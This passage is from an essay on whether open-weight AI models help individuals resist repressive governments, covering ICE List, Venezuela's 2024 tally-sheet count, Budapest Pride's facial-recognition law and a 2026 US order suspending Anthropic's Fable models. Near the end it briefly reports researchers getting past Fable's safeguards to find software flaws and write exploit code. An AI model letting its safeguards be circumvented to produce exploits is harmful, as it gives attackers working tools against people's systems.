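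Amodei was replying to Gavin Baker, an investor who had argued that if AI is dangerous, society must either leave it to a few companies and politicians or spread it as widely as possible, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. Baker thinks that trusting absolute power to look after humanity has rarely turned out well. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, sided with Baker and called frontier AI "too powerful to centralize", according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Sacks also argued that testing models before release would create long queues, and that Anthropic wants rules that only it can easily meet.

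Amodei considers Baker's choice a false one because fair institutions can spread power too. His example is the courts, which protect vulnerable people far better than mob justice does. *taxi driver*, a newsletter post about the exchange, also calls the choice too black and white, and says the United States treats firearms as too dangerous both to centralise and to distribute. Kahn agrees with Amodei and points out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them.

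Baker and Sacks may be right about the danger of central control, but they don't explain how a person with one graphics card would resist an organisation with 100,000. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, comes closer to an answer. He compares open AI to the printing press and the internet, which made people more capable by giving them access to knowledge. A reader of a banned book needs only one copy and the ability to read it, however many presses the government has. LeCun also argues that society needs AI systems with varied values for the same reason it needs varied media.

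Amodei's argument for institutions is strongest in a functioning democracy, where independent judges can restrain an AI company. It is weaker under tyranny, because the judges may be corrupt. Montesinos, for example, paid Peru's judges every month. Gladstein's argument for a private copy is strongest in such cases, where the institutions have already failed.

### When the state's lead matters

Whether Amodei's objection applies depends on the task. Some tasks only require the defender to have a good enough model, however much better the government's is, while others require the defender to match or outdo the government.

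Translation belongs to the first kind. If a local model can turn a prisoner's letter from Farsi into accurate English, a ministry with a million chips can't make the translation worse. Searching leaked files is similar. Suppose a journalist has 100,000 pages of about 700 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) and a workstation that reads 1,000 tokens a second. The workstation would need about 19 hours to read the archive. A data centre might finish in a minute, but the journalist loses little by waiting a day.

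Keeping the police out of a phone is the second kind, because the defence has to be as good as the attack. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, which even a poor police force could afford. Software companies can use the same models to find flaws first, but an activist with an old phone still has to wait for an update and install it.

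Competing for attention online also depends on relative strength. Suppose each side's share of what people see is proportional to its computing power, and a ministry has 1,000 chips to the activist's one. Her share is about 0.1 per cent. If a new open model makes every chip twice as productive, both sides double their output and her share stays the same. Without an open model or access to a hosted one, her share would be zero, so open weights have helped, though not by much. In practice, attention doesn't follow quantity so closely, and one striking video can beat thousands of dull posts, as the Peruvian tape did against a government that had bought most of television.

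Some tasks move from the first kind to the second once the government reacts. Sorting a genuine archive requires only a competent model. If the ministry then releases 50 forged archives that resemble it, the journalist has to tell real documents from the best forgeries the ministry can produce. A source inside the ministry who can confirm one document may then help more than a better model.

One person with a modest model can be useful in the first three of the five steps between an abuse and its remedy, because those steps involve many tasks of the first kind, while enforcement involves hardly any.

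### Naming masked officers

One activist project shows what a small group can and cannot do with AI. Dominick Skinner, an Irish immigration activist who lives in the Netherlands, founded the website ICE List in June 2025. It publishes the names of people who work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, and links them to particular incidents where possible. ICE officers often wear masks during arrests. Skinner estimated that he and a group of volunteers had used AI to help identify at least 20 masked officials (Ng, *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?*).

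That figure is Skinner's own, and it counts the names the group published but does not show how many were wrong. Someone wrongly named as a masked officer may face threats over an arrest they had nothing to do with. If each identification had a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 20 were right would be 12 per cent, and about two innocent people would be on the list. At 99 per cent, the chance of at least one error would still be 18 per cent. Independent evidence, such as a colleague's confirmation or a court record, would reduce the risk, but it takes longer to gather than a software match.

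People disagree about what to call this. ICE List describes itself as a journalistic accountability project, according to TechRepublic's *Leaked Data Exposes Thousands of Border Patrol, ICE Agents*. Police1, a news site for police officers, calls it a doxxing site in *‘ICE List’ doxxing site alleges DHS whistleblower leaked identities of 4,500 agents*. Doxxing means publishing private details that expose a person to harassment. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, has accused the site of publishing officers' contact details. The site has published names but no home addresses, phone numbers or email addresses.

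The case for calling it accountability is strongest when the site connects an officer to a specific arrest, because someone injured in that arrest then knows whom to name in a complaint. The case is weaker for an employee who handles payroll and has never arrested anyone. Publishing a name alone, even an accurate one, can lead to threats, and the software that identifies a masked officer could also identify a masked protester.

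In 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, introduced a bill to prohibit doxxing federal officers. Such a law might deter volunteers in the United States, but it would be harder to enforce against Skinner in the Netherlands. If he uses a hosted AI service, the company that runs it could also close his account.

The site's biggest disclosure came from a leak, not from AI. On 7 January 2026 an ICE officer shot and killed Renée Good in Minneapolis. Soon afterwards, by Skinner's account, one Department of Homeland Security employee who already had access to the records gave him information about roughly 4,500 staff, about 2,000 of them frontline officers and 2,500 in support roles. That was 225 times as many people as the 20 officers Skinner had counted in 2025. Skinner said the shooting had prompted the leak. Someone then overwhelmed the website with traffic and took it offline for a time.

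## A network of election witnesses: Venezuela in 2024

ICE List's biggest disclosure took only one leaker, because the government kept all the names in one place. In July 2024, Venezuela's opposition had to prove who had won a presidential election without such a leaker. It posted witnesses beside voting machines across the country, and they brought out the results on separate sheets of paper.

President Nicolás Maduro was seeking a third term. María Corina Machado had won the opposition's primary with more than 90 per cent of the vote, but the government barred her from running, so Edmundo González, a little-known retired diplomat, stood in her place. Maduro's allies controlled the National Electoral Council (CNE), which counts the votes. Shortly after midnight on 29 July, the CNE declared that Maduro had won by 51.2 per cent to 44.2. It blamed a cyberattack for delays and gave no results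 for individual polling stations. The UN Panel of Experts' *Interim Report* (2024) found no precedent in contemporary democratic elections for declaring a winner without publishing such results.

### A voting system with a paper trail

Venezuelans vote on a touchscreen. The machine prints a receipt, which the voter checks and drops into a box. When voting ends, the machine prints a tally sheet with each candidate's total, and every candidate's witness has a legal right to a copy. Poll workers are also supposed to open about half the boxes and count the receipts by hand in front of the witnesses. Kronick (2024), in *On the validity of vote counts published by the Venezuelan opposition*, argues that a match between the hand count, the tally sheet and the published figures rules out fraud in the count. A Venezuelan journalist told her that poll workers probably open closer to 30 per cent of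 the boxes, which is still thousands of boxes.

According to The New York Review of Books, the government had built this system to stop its opponents from stealing an election and to silence anyone who doubted its victories. In 2013, when Maduro won by 1.5 percentage points, the paper receipts supported the result.

Each voting machine prints its tally sheet before it sends anything to the CNE, so a single order can cut the transmission lines but can't stop the 30,000 machines from printing.

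On election night, only three CNE officials could see the full results, according to the Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025), the final report of an American organisation that observed the vote. Any one of them might have been able to expose the fraud alone by leaking the complete count. Without a leak, the opposition had to rebuild the count from outside the CNE.

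### Collecting the sheets

ABC News' *Venezuela's opposition secured over 80% of crucial vote tally sheets* describes how the opposition collected the sheets. The campaign had 90,000 party representatives, about three for every voting machine. In the months before the vote, tens of thousands of volunteers attended workshops, where they learned that the law allowed them to stay until the machine had sent its results. Representatives were not to leave without the tally sheet. They used a custom app to scan the sheet's QR code, which contains the vote totals. Other volunteers then took the sheets by motorcycle, car and boat to places with special scanners.

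Counting everyone who helped gives a much larger number. The political scientists Javier Corrales and Dorothy Kronick write that "hundreds of thousands of people worked in concert" to collect the results (quoted in e-lected, 2025, a blog about electronic voting).

Some witnesses met with force. VOA reports that a soldier dragged an opposition observer into a bathroom and locked him in until the polling station closed. After his release, an electoral official secretly gave him a copy of the tally sheet.

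Assigning people to particular machines also reduced the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone waits for somebody else to act. A witness in a village school knew that if she went home, probably nobody else would bring out her machine's tally sheet.

The campaign put the results online within two days. The two sides' figures could hardly have been further apart:

| Source of the figures | Machines covered | González | Maduro |
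|---|---|---|---|
| CNE, 29 July | 80% | 4,445,978 | 5,150,092 |
| CNE, 2 August | 97% | 5,326,104 | 6,408,844 |
| Tally sheets, as the Carter Center counted them | 81.7% | 7,156,462 | 3,241,461 |
| Tally sheets, in Kronick's later data | 82.8% | 7,303,480 | 3,316,142 |

### Why the sheets were hard to deny

MOE's *Review of tally sheets and electoral documents Venezuela 2024* (2024), by Colombian election observers, lists what each downloadable image contains: the names, identity numbers and signatures of the polling station's members, the QR code, and a hash. The hash is a code the machine calculates from its own record of the votes, and it changes completely if anyone alters that record. The UN panel thought these features together would be "very difficult to be fabricated".

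Voters could also enter their identity number on the website and see the sheet from the machine they had used. Maduro's witnesses had a right to copies too. A forger would therefore have had to defend every sheet, because one genuine sheet with different totals could have discredited the whole collection. Kronick, writing in late August, knew of no credible sheet that contradicted those on the website.

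Outsiders checked the evidence in several ways:

- **Recounting.** Garcia Cano, Goodman and Kastanis (2024), in *Vote tallies provided by Venezuela opposition casts doubt on official election results*, describe how the Associated Press (AP) used a program to read the QR codes. It extracted data from 96 per cent of the images and counted 6.89 million votes for González and 3.13 million for Maduro. The AP could not verify that the sheets were authentic. The Hill's *Venezuela's opposition trounced Maduro, election receipts show* reports that the Washington Post reached almost the same totals.
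- **Comparing images with data.** The Carter Center took a random sample of 100 machines and found no differences between the photographs and the campaign's figures. If 3 per cent of the entries had been wrong, a sample that size would have come out clean only about 5 per cent of the time.
- **Inspecting the sheets.** The Carter Center also examined paper originals and found the correct security paper, signatures and codes. The UN panel found all the security features in a small sample, but did not review the vote totals.
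- **Matching them with other records.** Caracas Chronicles' *More Evidence Backs the Election Results Published by the Venezuelan Opposition* (2024) reports that fact-checkers matched videos and photos from polling stations to the published sheets, apart from small discrepancies that were often human error.
- **Looking for statistical signs of fraud.** Kronick cites an analysis by the political scientist Walter Mebane, which found that the campaign's data were not fraudulent.

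The recounts alone would not have caught a well-made forgery, because they assumed the images were genuine. The inspections and the videos are better evidence against forgery. Someone could still have rigged the machines themselves, but Kronick points out that the opposition would have had to corrupt the software of a supplier chosen by the government, and that every official with a contradictory hand count would have had to keep quiet about it.

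Maduro's side objected that some sheets lacked signatures. Garcia Cano and her colleagues note that soldiers and government supporters had kept some opposition representatives out of the polling stations where they would have signed. In August, *Venezuela's Disputed Election and the Path Forward*, from the Washington think tank CEPR, treated the dispute as one between two incompatible sets of results. But only the opposition had released anything that others could check. The CNE also cancelled three audits, one of which would have compared its central records with the machines' memories and the paper receipts.

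Today a government could use AI to produce thousands of convincing images of false sheets, much as it could dismiss a video like the Peruvian one as a fake. It would have more trouble producing the paper originals or changing what the people in each room remember.

### How many sheets were enough

Voting machines without a published tally sheet had 3,576,544 registered voters. The Carter Center calculated that even if every one of them had voted for Maduro, he would have finished about 338,000 votes behind.

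The opposition had only just enough sheets for this argument. González's lead was equal to about 22 per cent of the registered voters at the machines covered. If c is the share of all registered voters that the sheets cover, his lead is larger than the number of missing voters when:

0.22 × c > 1 − c

This requires c to be above about 82 per cent, and the sheets covered 83.2 per cent. If about 400 of the 24,532 sheets had also been missing, the rest would not have ruled out, in theory, a Maduro win.

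Complete proof was therefore a threshold good with k at roughly 24,000 sheets. With so many machines, a small difference in the witnesses' success rate could determine whether the campaign reached that threshold. If each sheet had an independent 82 per cent chance of reaching the campaign, the campaign would almost certainly have passed it, but at 79 per cent it would almost certainly have fallen short. Real failures weren't independent, since one commander could tell soldiers at many polling stations to turn witnesses away.

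Convincing someone who accepts statistical estimates takes far fewer tally sheets. Altavista, a separate opposition count, predicted the result accurately from a sample of about 1,000. The number of witnesses the opposition needed therefore depended on how determined the doubters were, and the government would use any gap in the sheets to dispute the result.

### The hours before the announcement

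Polls closed at 6 p.m. The network's count was slower than the government's. *Information Asymmetries and Outside Options on Election Day* (Morales-Arilla and Partipilo Cornielles, 2026) uses the times when machines printed the sheets and volunteers scanned them to reconstruct what each side could have known.

| | Government | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Sheets available | Over 75% by 9 p.m. | About 25% by midnight |
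| González's win statistically certain | Before 7 p.m. | Soon after 9 p.m. |
| González's win arithmetically certain | About 8 p.m. | Not that night |

The opposition didn't have the forecasting method behind the 9 p.m. figure, so it remained unsure for longer. The flow of results to the CNE was disrupted for two hours from about 7.30 p.m., and officials kept opposition witnesses out of the central counting rooms. Near midnight, an opposition spokesman admitted that his side had only about 30 per cent of the sheets. The CNE declared Maduro the winner shortly afterwards.

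Morales-Arilla and Partipilo Cornielles explain the opposition's caution with a game. The opposition gains V if a fraud fails and loses J if the government punishes it for protesting. A fraud succeeds with probability a if the opposition protests boldly and with a higher probability, b, if it holds back. If the opposition knows that the government has cheated, the net value of acting boldly is:

D = V × (b − a) − J × a

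But the government may really have won, in which case a bold protest brings only punishment. If θ is the chance that the government won, the opposition does better to hold back when θ is greater than D/(J + D). With invented values of V = 10, J = 4, a = 0.5 and b = 0.9, D is 2 and the cut-off is one in three. An opposition that sees a 40 per cent chance of an honest government win therefore stays quiet, although it would protest if it knew the government had lost.

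This explains why a few hours could matter, but it may exaggerate the opposition's doubt. The sheets it already had showed González with about 70 per cent of the vote. Venezuelan law also forbids anyone to announce a result before the CNE does, which was another reason to wait. By about 1 a.m., Machado was already calling González the president-elect.

An earlier case from Chile suggests what faster proof might achieve. In 1988 the military government delayed the official count of a plebiscite on Augusto Pinochet's rule. General Fernando Matthei, a member of the ruling junta, told reporters on his way into the presidential palace that Pinochet had lost, citing the opposition's count. The junta then refused Pinochet emergency powers. Matthei needed only a sentence, but he relied on a network's figures, and his command made his opinion matter. No Venezuelan general made a similar public statement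 in 2024.

### Arrests, an inauguration and a foreign army

Protests began on 29 July, before most of the sheets were online, so evidently many people did not wait for the full proof. Reuters' *Lack of Venezuela vote results without precedent, UN panel says* (2024) reported at least 2,400 arrests and about 23 deaths by mid-August. According to JURIST's *Venezuela continues unchecked mass political persecution, UN report finds* (2025), UN investigators later presented evidence of 25 protest-related deaths on 29 and 30 July, about a dozen of which reportedly involved state security forces. Masked men ransacked the opposition's headquarters. Machado went into hiding, and González fled to Spain in September.

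The published sheets carried names and identity numbers, which made them credible but also let the police see who had been in each polling station. The UN panel heard reports of threats against party witnesses and polling officials, though it didn't link the threats to the website.

The Supreme Court upheld Maduro's victory on 22 August after examining material that the opposition's representatives were not allowed to see. The court had also intervened against the opposition in a 2021 election for governor of the state of Barinas. The opposition's tally sheets showed that its candidate had won, and the CNE seemed ready to accept them, but the court then ruled him ineligible for office.

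The proof had more effect abroad. The United States recognised González as the winner on 1 August, and even the friendly governments of Brazil and Colombia asked Maduro to publish detailed results. In December, a UN committee ordered Venezuela to preserve the sheets, as JURIST's *UN Human Rights Council orders Venezuela to preserve electoral materials amid investigation* (2024) reports. None of this gave González control of any ministry or barracks, and Maduro began his third term on 10 January 2025.

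US forces removed Maduro in January 2026. Delcy Rodríguez, his vice-president, has governed since as acting president. Espinoza (2026), in *Crecen las presiones por elecciones presidenciales tras ocho meses de gobierno tutelado*, describes growing pressure in September for a presidential election after eight months of government under outside supervision. Machado's return to the country added to that pressure, according to La República's *El líder venezolano se compromete a celebrar elecciones mientras Machado ejerce presión* (2026). On 29 October, Rodríguez promised elections under a "renewed" electoral authority but set no date. She argued that her knowledge of the Venezuelan state made her "the right person" to lead the change (MercoPress, *I am the right person*, 2026).

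The sheets probably made Maduro's removal easier to defend, because few governments could still describe him as the elected president. No one can know whether Washington would have acted without them. They certainly didn't decide who replaced him. González would have taken office if they had, but Maduro's deputy governed Venezuela for most of 2026.

### Newsreaders generated by AI

Reporters covering these events were also at risk. The Carter Center cites a journalists' union that counted 14 foreign correspondents expelled in nine days. It also cites a monitoring group that found 62 media and human rights organisations blocked online during the elections. More than a hundred journalists and outlets had joined an alliance, VenezuelaVota, to cover the vote.

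In August 2024 Connectas, a journalism organisation based in Colombia, launched Operación Retuit ("Operation Retweet"). Two AI-generated presenters, El Pana and La Chama, read news that independent Venezuelan outlets had reported. The project relied on viewers to share the videos. Venezuela had about 14 million social media users, but the government announced a temporary block on X that month.

The artificial presenters reduced the risk that the police would recognise a journalist from a broadcast. An unseen human narrator would have given much of the same protection, although somebody might have known the voice. The reporters still had to telephone sources and visit prisoners' families, and the police could identify them that way.

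### What AI could do with fewer people

AI would not have saved much work on the tally sheets, because the QR codes had already removed the need to type in results and the AP read nearly 24,000 images with an ordinary program. A model that can interpret poor photographs might have recovered some of the 4 per cent that the program couldn't read.

AI would have helped most with forecasting. Morales-Arilla and Partipilo Cornielles's reconstruction ran 5,000 simulations for every five minutes of election night, starting from the 2013 results and adjusting as nearby machines reported. Two or three people with a capable model could now write and test such a program before an election, and an open-weight model would let them do it without showing their plans to a company. With such a program in 2024, they might have been confident of the result nearly three hours before the CNE's announcement.

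A small team could also use AI to build the app, answer witnesses' legal questions and match videos to sheets. Some of this resembles the software that Venezuelan and other activists have learned to make with AI agents.

But someone still had to stand beside each machine. By law, an accredited witness receives the copy of the tally sheet, and a soldier who ignores her will also ignore a chatbot on her phone. People also had to watch the hand count, sign the sheet and carry it past the police. Replacing them with cameras, even if the government had allowed it, would have weakened the evidence, which was strong partly because thousands of people could each confirm a small piece of it.

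### Whether a network counts as one

In one sense, a single defender was enough to prove the fraud. To observers abroad, the opposition looked like one defender, with one website and one set of figures. It could also act as one, because its leaders decided when to publish without needing a vote from the witnesses.

The people inside the network would see it differently, because their sheets had to be added together and were proof only once there were enough of them. So k should count the people who have to succeed at a step, however few organisations they belong to. Proof took one leaked tape in Peru but about 24,000 sheets in Venezuela, which shows that many people can be needed well before anyone has to hold a mass protest or enforce a court order.

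An open model might help an existing network work faster or reduce its office staff from fifty to five, but a lone activist who downloads the same model gains no witnesses. She can do the network's work only if an insider gives her the complete count, as one of the CNE's three officials could have done.

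## An opposition-run city: Budapest Pride in 2025

In 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches, the annual demonstrations for the rights of lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender (LGBT) people, and let the police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. The mayor of Budapest, an opponent of Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, hosted the capital's march anyway. Venezuela's opposition had needed thousands of people to prove what the government had done, but nobody had to prove the abuse in Hungary because it was in a published law. The case is therefore about the last two steps, coordinating a response and enforcing a remedy, where a lone defender ought to be weakest.

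Hungary was a milder case than Venezuela. Orbán had governed since 2010, but he still had to win elections, and he lost the one in April 2026.

### What the law banned

In 2021 parliament restricted under-18s' access to content that depicts or promotes homosexuality or gender change. A bill introduced on 17 March 2025 extended that rule to demonstrations. Parliament passed it the next day by 136 votes to 27, and it took effect on 15 April. A constitutional amendment passed on 14 April put children's right to protection above every other fundamental right except the right to life. The government said the changes would protect children better, according to CMS's *Hungary amends constitutional and statutory provisions on the right of assembly*.

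A legal analysis, the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Legislative bullying of protesters*, sets out the main rules:

- **The ban.** The police must prohibit any assembly that breaks the 2021 rule or displays a "substantial element" of the restricted content. The law doesn't define that phrase.
- **The fine.** People who attend can receive a fine of 6,500 to 200,000 forints (€16 to €500). The state collects unpaid fines as taxes, and nobody can do community service instead.
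- **Facial recognition.** The police may use it to identify suspects in any petty offence. Before, they could use it only for the few petty offences that carried a custodial sentence.

The maximum fine was about 40 per cent of the median salary, according to Reclaim's *Hungary's Pride Ban*. Organisers of a banned march faced up to a year in prison.

The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group, called the facial recognition power disproportionate because it covered every petty offence. Such an offence can be as minor as stepping off the pavement. Police in the city of Szeged fined a man 39,000 forints (about €95) for doing so at a 29 March protest of 100 to 150 people. They didn't stop him at the time but later identified him from public videos. An employee of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (HCLU) thought they had probably used facial recognition, more than two weeks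 before the new law allowed it.

### From a photograph to a fine

To identify a marcher, the police send a picture of the face to the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences, which checks it against state databases of identity cards and passports. Such systems turn each face into a list of numbers and look for the stored portraits with the closest numbers. An officer then has to open a case, establish that the person committed the offence, and issue the fine.

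A sharp picture taken from the front usually gives a good match, but a camera above a crowd records many hats, sunglasses and half-turned heads. Large databases also produce more false matches. If the software wrongly matched two strangers once in a million comparisons, each search of a database of 8 million portraits would return about eight wrong people on average, and somebody would have to rule them out. Foreign visitors may not be in the databases. Marchers could cover their faces, but Hungarian law prohibits that at assemblies.

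Even a correct match doesn't prove the offence. Under the 2025 provision, people commit it if they stay after the police have told them, on the spot, that the assembly is prohibited, and a photograph of someone on a bridge doesn't show what they had heard.

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on the uses of AI, might have prohibited some of this. Since February 2025 it has banned police from identifying people in public places in "real time", with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. Attending a banned march is not one of the exceptions, so whether the ban applied depended on how soon police tried to identify the marchers. If cameras on the route had sent faces straight to the institute for matching, the ban would very probably have applied. If officers had picked out stills from the footage days later, the system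 would have been legal but classed as high-risk, and the duties for high-risk systems were not due to apply until August 2026 at the earliest. No marcher received a fine that could have brought the question to court.

The Heinrich Böll Foundation's analysis relies instead on EU data protection law, which treats face data as sensitive. Attendance at Pride also reveals a person's political opinions.

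### The mayor's event

Gergely Karácsony, a Green, won re-election as mayor in 2024 by 293 votes. In June 2025 he and the foundation that runs Budapest Pride announced that the city would hold the march as a municipal event that revived a celebration of the Soviet army's departure from Hungary. Karácsony argued that the law on assembly didn't cover a city's own events, so the police had no power to ban this one.

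The police banned it anyway, and the organisers didn't appeal. Rights groups had already gone to court over police bans on a demonstration of their own. The Curia, Hungary's supreme court, overturned two bans and then upheld a third.

The justice minister warned Karácsony that he could go to prison for a year. In the city assembly, members from Orbán's party, Fidesz, attached a motion about Pride to every item on the agenda for 25 June. Members from both Fidesz and Tisza, then the main national opposition party, stayed away, and the meeting moved to 30 June, after the march had taken place.

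Temporary cameras went up along the route. On 28 June the crowd set off from the park beside City Hall. The police had given a far-right party permission to use the bridge on the planned route, so the marchers crossed the Danube on a different one.

Many estimates put the 2025 crowd at 100,000 to 200,000, up from about 35,000 the year before. *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures* (Robson, 2026) gives a quarter of a million. The organisers estimated 350,000 to 400,000, according to *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (Czene, 2026). Only their estimate would pass Chenoweth's 3.5 per cent threshold, which is about 330,000 people in Hungary, and organisers have an obvious reason to prefer a high figure.

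The police did not arrest or fine anyone for attending. They said they would not pursue participants because the police and the organisers had given contradictory information about whether the march was legal. The interior ministry said it would not use facial recognition to punish participants.

### The case against Karácsony

But police questioned Karácsony, the organiser, as a suspect in August 2025, and prosecutors charged him on 28 January 2026 with violating the freedom of association and assembly, according to ma.hu's *Ejtették a vádat Karácsony Gergellyel szemben a Budapest Pride szervezése miatti ügyben* (2026). The prosecutors proposed a fine, which he said he would fight. In March the court suspended the case to wait for a ruling from Hungary's Constitutional Court.

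In April Tisza, led by Péter Magyar, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament. On 21 April the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 restrictions broke EU law. Orbán, who was still in office, said on 2 May that his government wouldn't carry out the ruling. Magyar replaced him later that month, and prosecutors dropped the charges on 4 June (Reuters, 2026, *Hungarian prosecutors drop charges against Budapest mayor for organising Pride march*). They said that after the ruling "the facts described in the indictment no longer constitute a crime" (Ellerton, 2026, *Charges Dropped Against Budapest Mayor Over 2025 Pride Parade*). It is impossible to know whether they would have followed the ruling under a prime minister who had rejected it.

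The march may have hurt Orbán by showing that people could defy him safely, but there is little reason to think it decided the election. Magyar didn't attend, and he avoided the subject of LGBT rights during the campaign.

The ban also outlasted Orbán's government. Police allowed the June 2026 march, but HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reports that rights groups were still asking for repeal that month, because officials could use the remaining provisions to harass marchers. Szabolcs Hegyi, a legal expert at HCLU, told Czene he suspected that the police had banned the 2025 march on Orbán's instructions and allowed the 2026 march because the government had changed. If so, a later government could tell the police to ban the march again.

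On 13 October 2026 parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the passages on homosexuality and transgender identity from the child protection law. The new wording restricts content that could "seriously impair" a child's development (Ellerton, 2026, *Hungarian Parliament Votes to Repeal the "Homo-Propaganda" Law*). Human rights advocates welcomed the change but still saw important gaps (Bayer, 2026, *Kurswechsel in Ungarn*). The ban on assemblies refers to the removed passages, so it has probably lost most of its force against Pride. The facial recognition power is in a separate law on petty offences, and Robson's account of the vote mentions no change to it. If that power still stands, the police can use it after any protest at which they allege a petty offence.

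### How turnout changes one marcher's risk

Before the march, the Heinrich Böll Foundation argued in its analysis that each participant would be safer if more people came. This is true as long as the state can process only a limited number of fines.

Let N be the number of marchers, F the number of fines the state can process, and m the share of marchers whom the cameras record well enough to identify. If the police choose at random among the people they can identify, one marcher's risk of a fine is:

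Risk = m or F/N, whichever is smaller

Suppose the state can process 10,000 fines of €500 and identify 60 per cent of the crowd. Automated processing removes the limit on F but doesn't change m.

| Marchers | Risk, 10,000 fines | Average cost | Risk, automated | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60% | €300 | 60% | €300 |
| 35,000 | 29% | €143 | 60% | €300 |
| 100,000 | 10% | €50 | 60% | €300 |
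| 200,000 | 5% | €25 | 60% | €300 |
| 400,000 | 2.5% | €12.50 | 60% | €300 |

Each person is 24 times safer in a crowd of 400,000 than in a crowd of 10,000, but only with the limit. Without it, a larger crowd gives no protection and only increases what the state collects, which would be €60 million from 200,000 marchers.

Software could already do much of this work by choosing the clearest frame of each face, searching the databases, filling in the form and passing unpaid fines to the tax office. bne IntelliNews' *Opposition lights smoke flares, sings Soviet anthem in parliament as Fidesz lawmakers* reports a similar fear among critics of the Hungarian law, who argued that the authorities could punish protesters remotely, with less need for a visible police crackdown. Even with such software, the police would have to show that each person had heard the warning, and if one in ten of the 120,000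 people fined went to court, judges would face 12,000 cases. A government might also hesitate to fine that many people less than a year before an election.

### What the mayor added to the crowd

The same numbers help to separate the mayor's contribution from the crowd's. If the state can process 10,000 fines, a woman who will march only if her average cost is €30 or less needs a crowd of at least 167,000. If 200,000 people all have the same limit, they might all march, or they might all stay at home because each expects the others to. Weingast's groups face the same difficulty in resisting a ruler.

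Karácsony could announce a time and place that everyone would hear about, which gave people reason to expect a large crowd. He also offered a legal argument. If the woman thinks there is an even chance that a court will accept it and cancel her fine, her expected fine halves, and she needs a crowd of only 83,000. Neither contribution replaces the other. If 1,000 people had come to the municipal event, the police could have fined everyone they identified, and the marchers could have relied only on the legal argument.

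If fines were automated, the crowd would no longer lower the woman's cost, but the legal argument would still cut it from €300 to €150. Even €150 is far too much for her, though the reduction suggests that legal protection would withstand automated enforcement better than safety in numbers would.

There is some evidence that the legal argument mattered in practice, since the police cited contradictory information as their reason for leaving participants alone. Officials who couldn't fine 100,000 people might have offered the same excuse. But a smaller march that autumn suggests that a staff shortage wasn't the only reason. On 4 October, between 7,000 and 8,000 people joined a banned Pride march in the southern city of Pécs, walking past police cars fitted with facial recognition cameras. Police identified 28 people and opened proceedings against four. They could probably have fined many more,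 so somebody seems to have decided against it. The large crowd in Budapest may have influenced that decision by making mass fines look politically foolish, a kind of protection the formula leaves out.

### What let the city act

Karácsony owed his position to voters, so Orbán couldn't simply dismiss him. The city had its own staff, budget and public spaces, so he could host an event without asking a ministry for help. He also had powerful allies abroad. A European commissioner appeared beside him at a press briefing the day before the march, and about 70 members of the European Parliament joined the march, where they would have witnessed any police violence.

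EU law helped more slowly. The European Commission was already suing Hungary over the 2021 law at the time of the march, but the ruling came ten months later, and Orbán then refused to comply. Frozen EU funds may have added to the pressure on his successor. Robson notes that shortly after the October vote, Hungary announced that the EU had agreed to release €4.2 billion, though the Commission's decision concerned the rule of law more generally.

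Few regions under authoritarian rule have these advantages. Where the government appoints mayors, an opposition politician like Karácsony would never take office. Where it controls the courts, they can remove candidates it dislikes, as Venezuela's Supreme Court did in the state of Barinas. The government can also take away a city's money. A mayor in such a place could still call people onto the streets, but would have little more protection than any other activist.

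Pécs shows that a march can go ahead without a city as its host. A youth organisation ran the march there, although the mayor joined in and gave a speech. The legal risk then fell on a private citizen, Géza Buzás-Hábel, whom prosecutors charged in February 2026. They dropped his case in June for the same reason as Karácsony's. But Pécs is also in the EU, and its marchers had already seen that those in Budapest went unpunished.

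### What an open model might change

No open-weight model played a known part in Budapest Pride. The march depended on the mayor's office, his legal argument, and people's willingness to march together.

A model could be more useful after a march, if the state had automated its fines. Suppose 120,000 people are fined and each uses a model to write an objection that fits her own case. If judges have to read every objection and can handle 10,000 a year, the last person would wait 12 years for a decision. The state would again have more cases than it could process, and marchers would again be safer in large numbers. This would work only if people could appeal before paying, and the government could respond by abolishing that right or automating the appeals too.

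A closed model could write the objections as well as an open one. An open model would matter more if the government demanded users' records or ordered AI companies to refuse to help write them. Marchers could also use a small model on their phones to blur strangers' faces before posting pictures, though simpler software can already do this. Blurring would make it harder for the police to identify people from public videos, which they did in Szeged, but it wouldn't affect footage from the police's own cameras.

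The police could use open models as well, to sort footage and draft fines, and no developer could cut them off.

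## A rival state that publishes its models

The mayor of Budapest had the support of the European Union, whose law bound Hungary's government. Most governments answer to no such body, but many have a rival state that may be glad to help their critics. Chinese companies publish the weights of models that are only months behind the best American ones, and people anywhere can download them. Users of American AI had a new reason to want these Chinese models in the summer of 2026, because the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models.

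The order was an export control, not an act of repression. But a repressive government could use the same kind of power against its critics, so it matters whether people had an alternative that their own government couldn't take away.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend software against hackers. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter telling it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. A single letter thus led to the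 kind of shutdown that disables all potential defenders together.

The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the letter to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards and made it find flaws in software and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, Washington had removed an American model because of a capability that a Chinese model already had.

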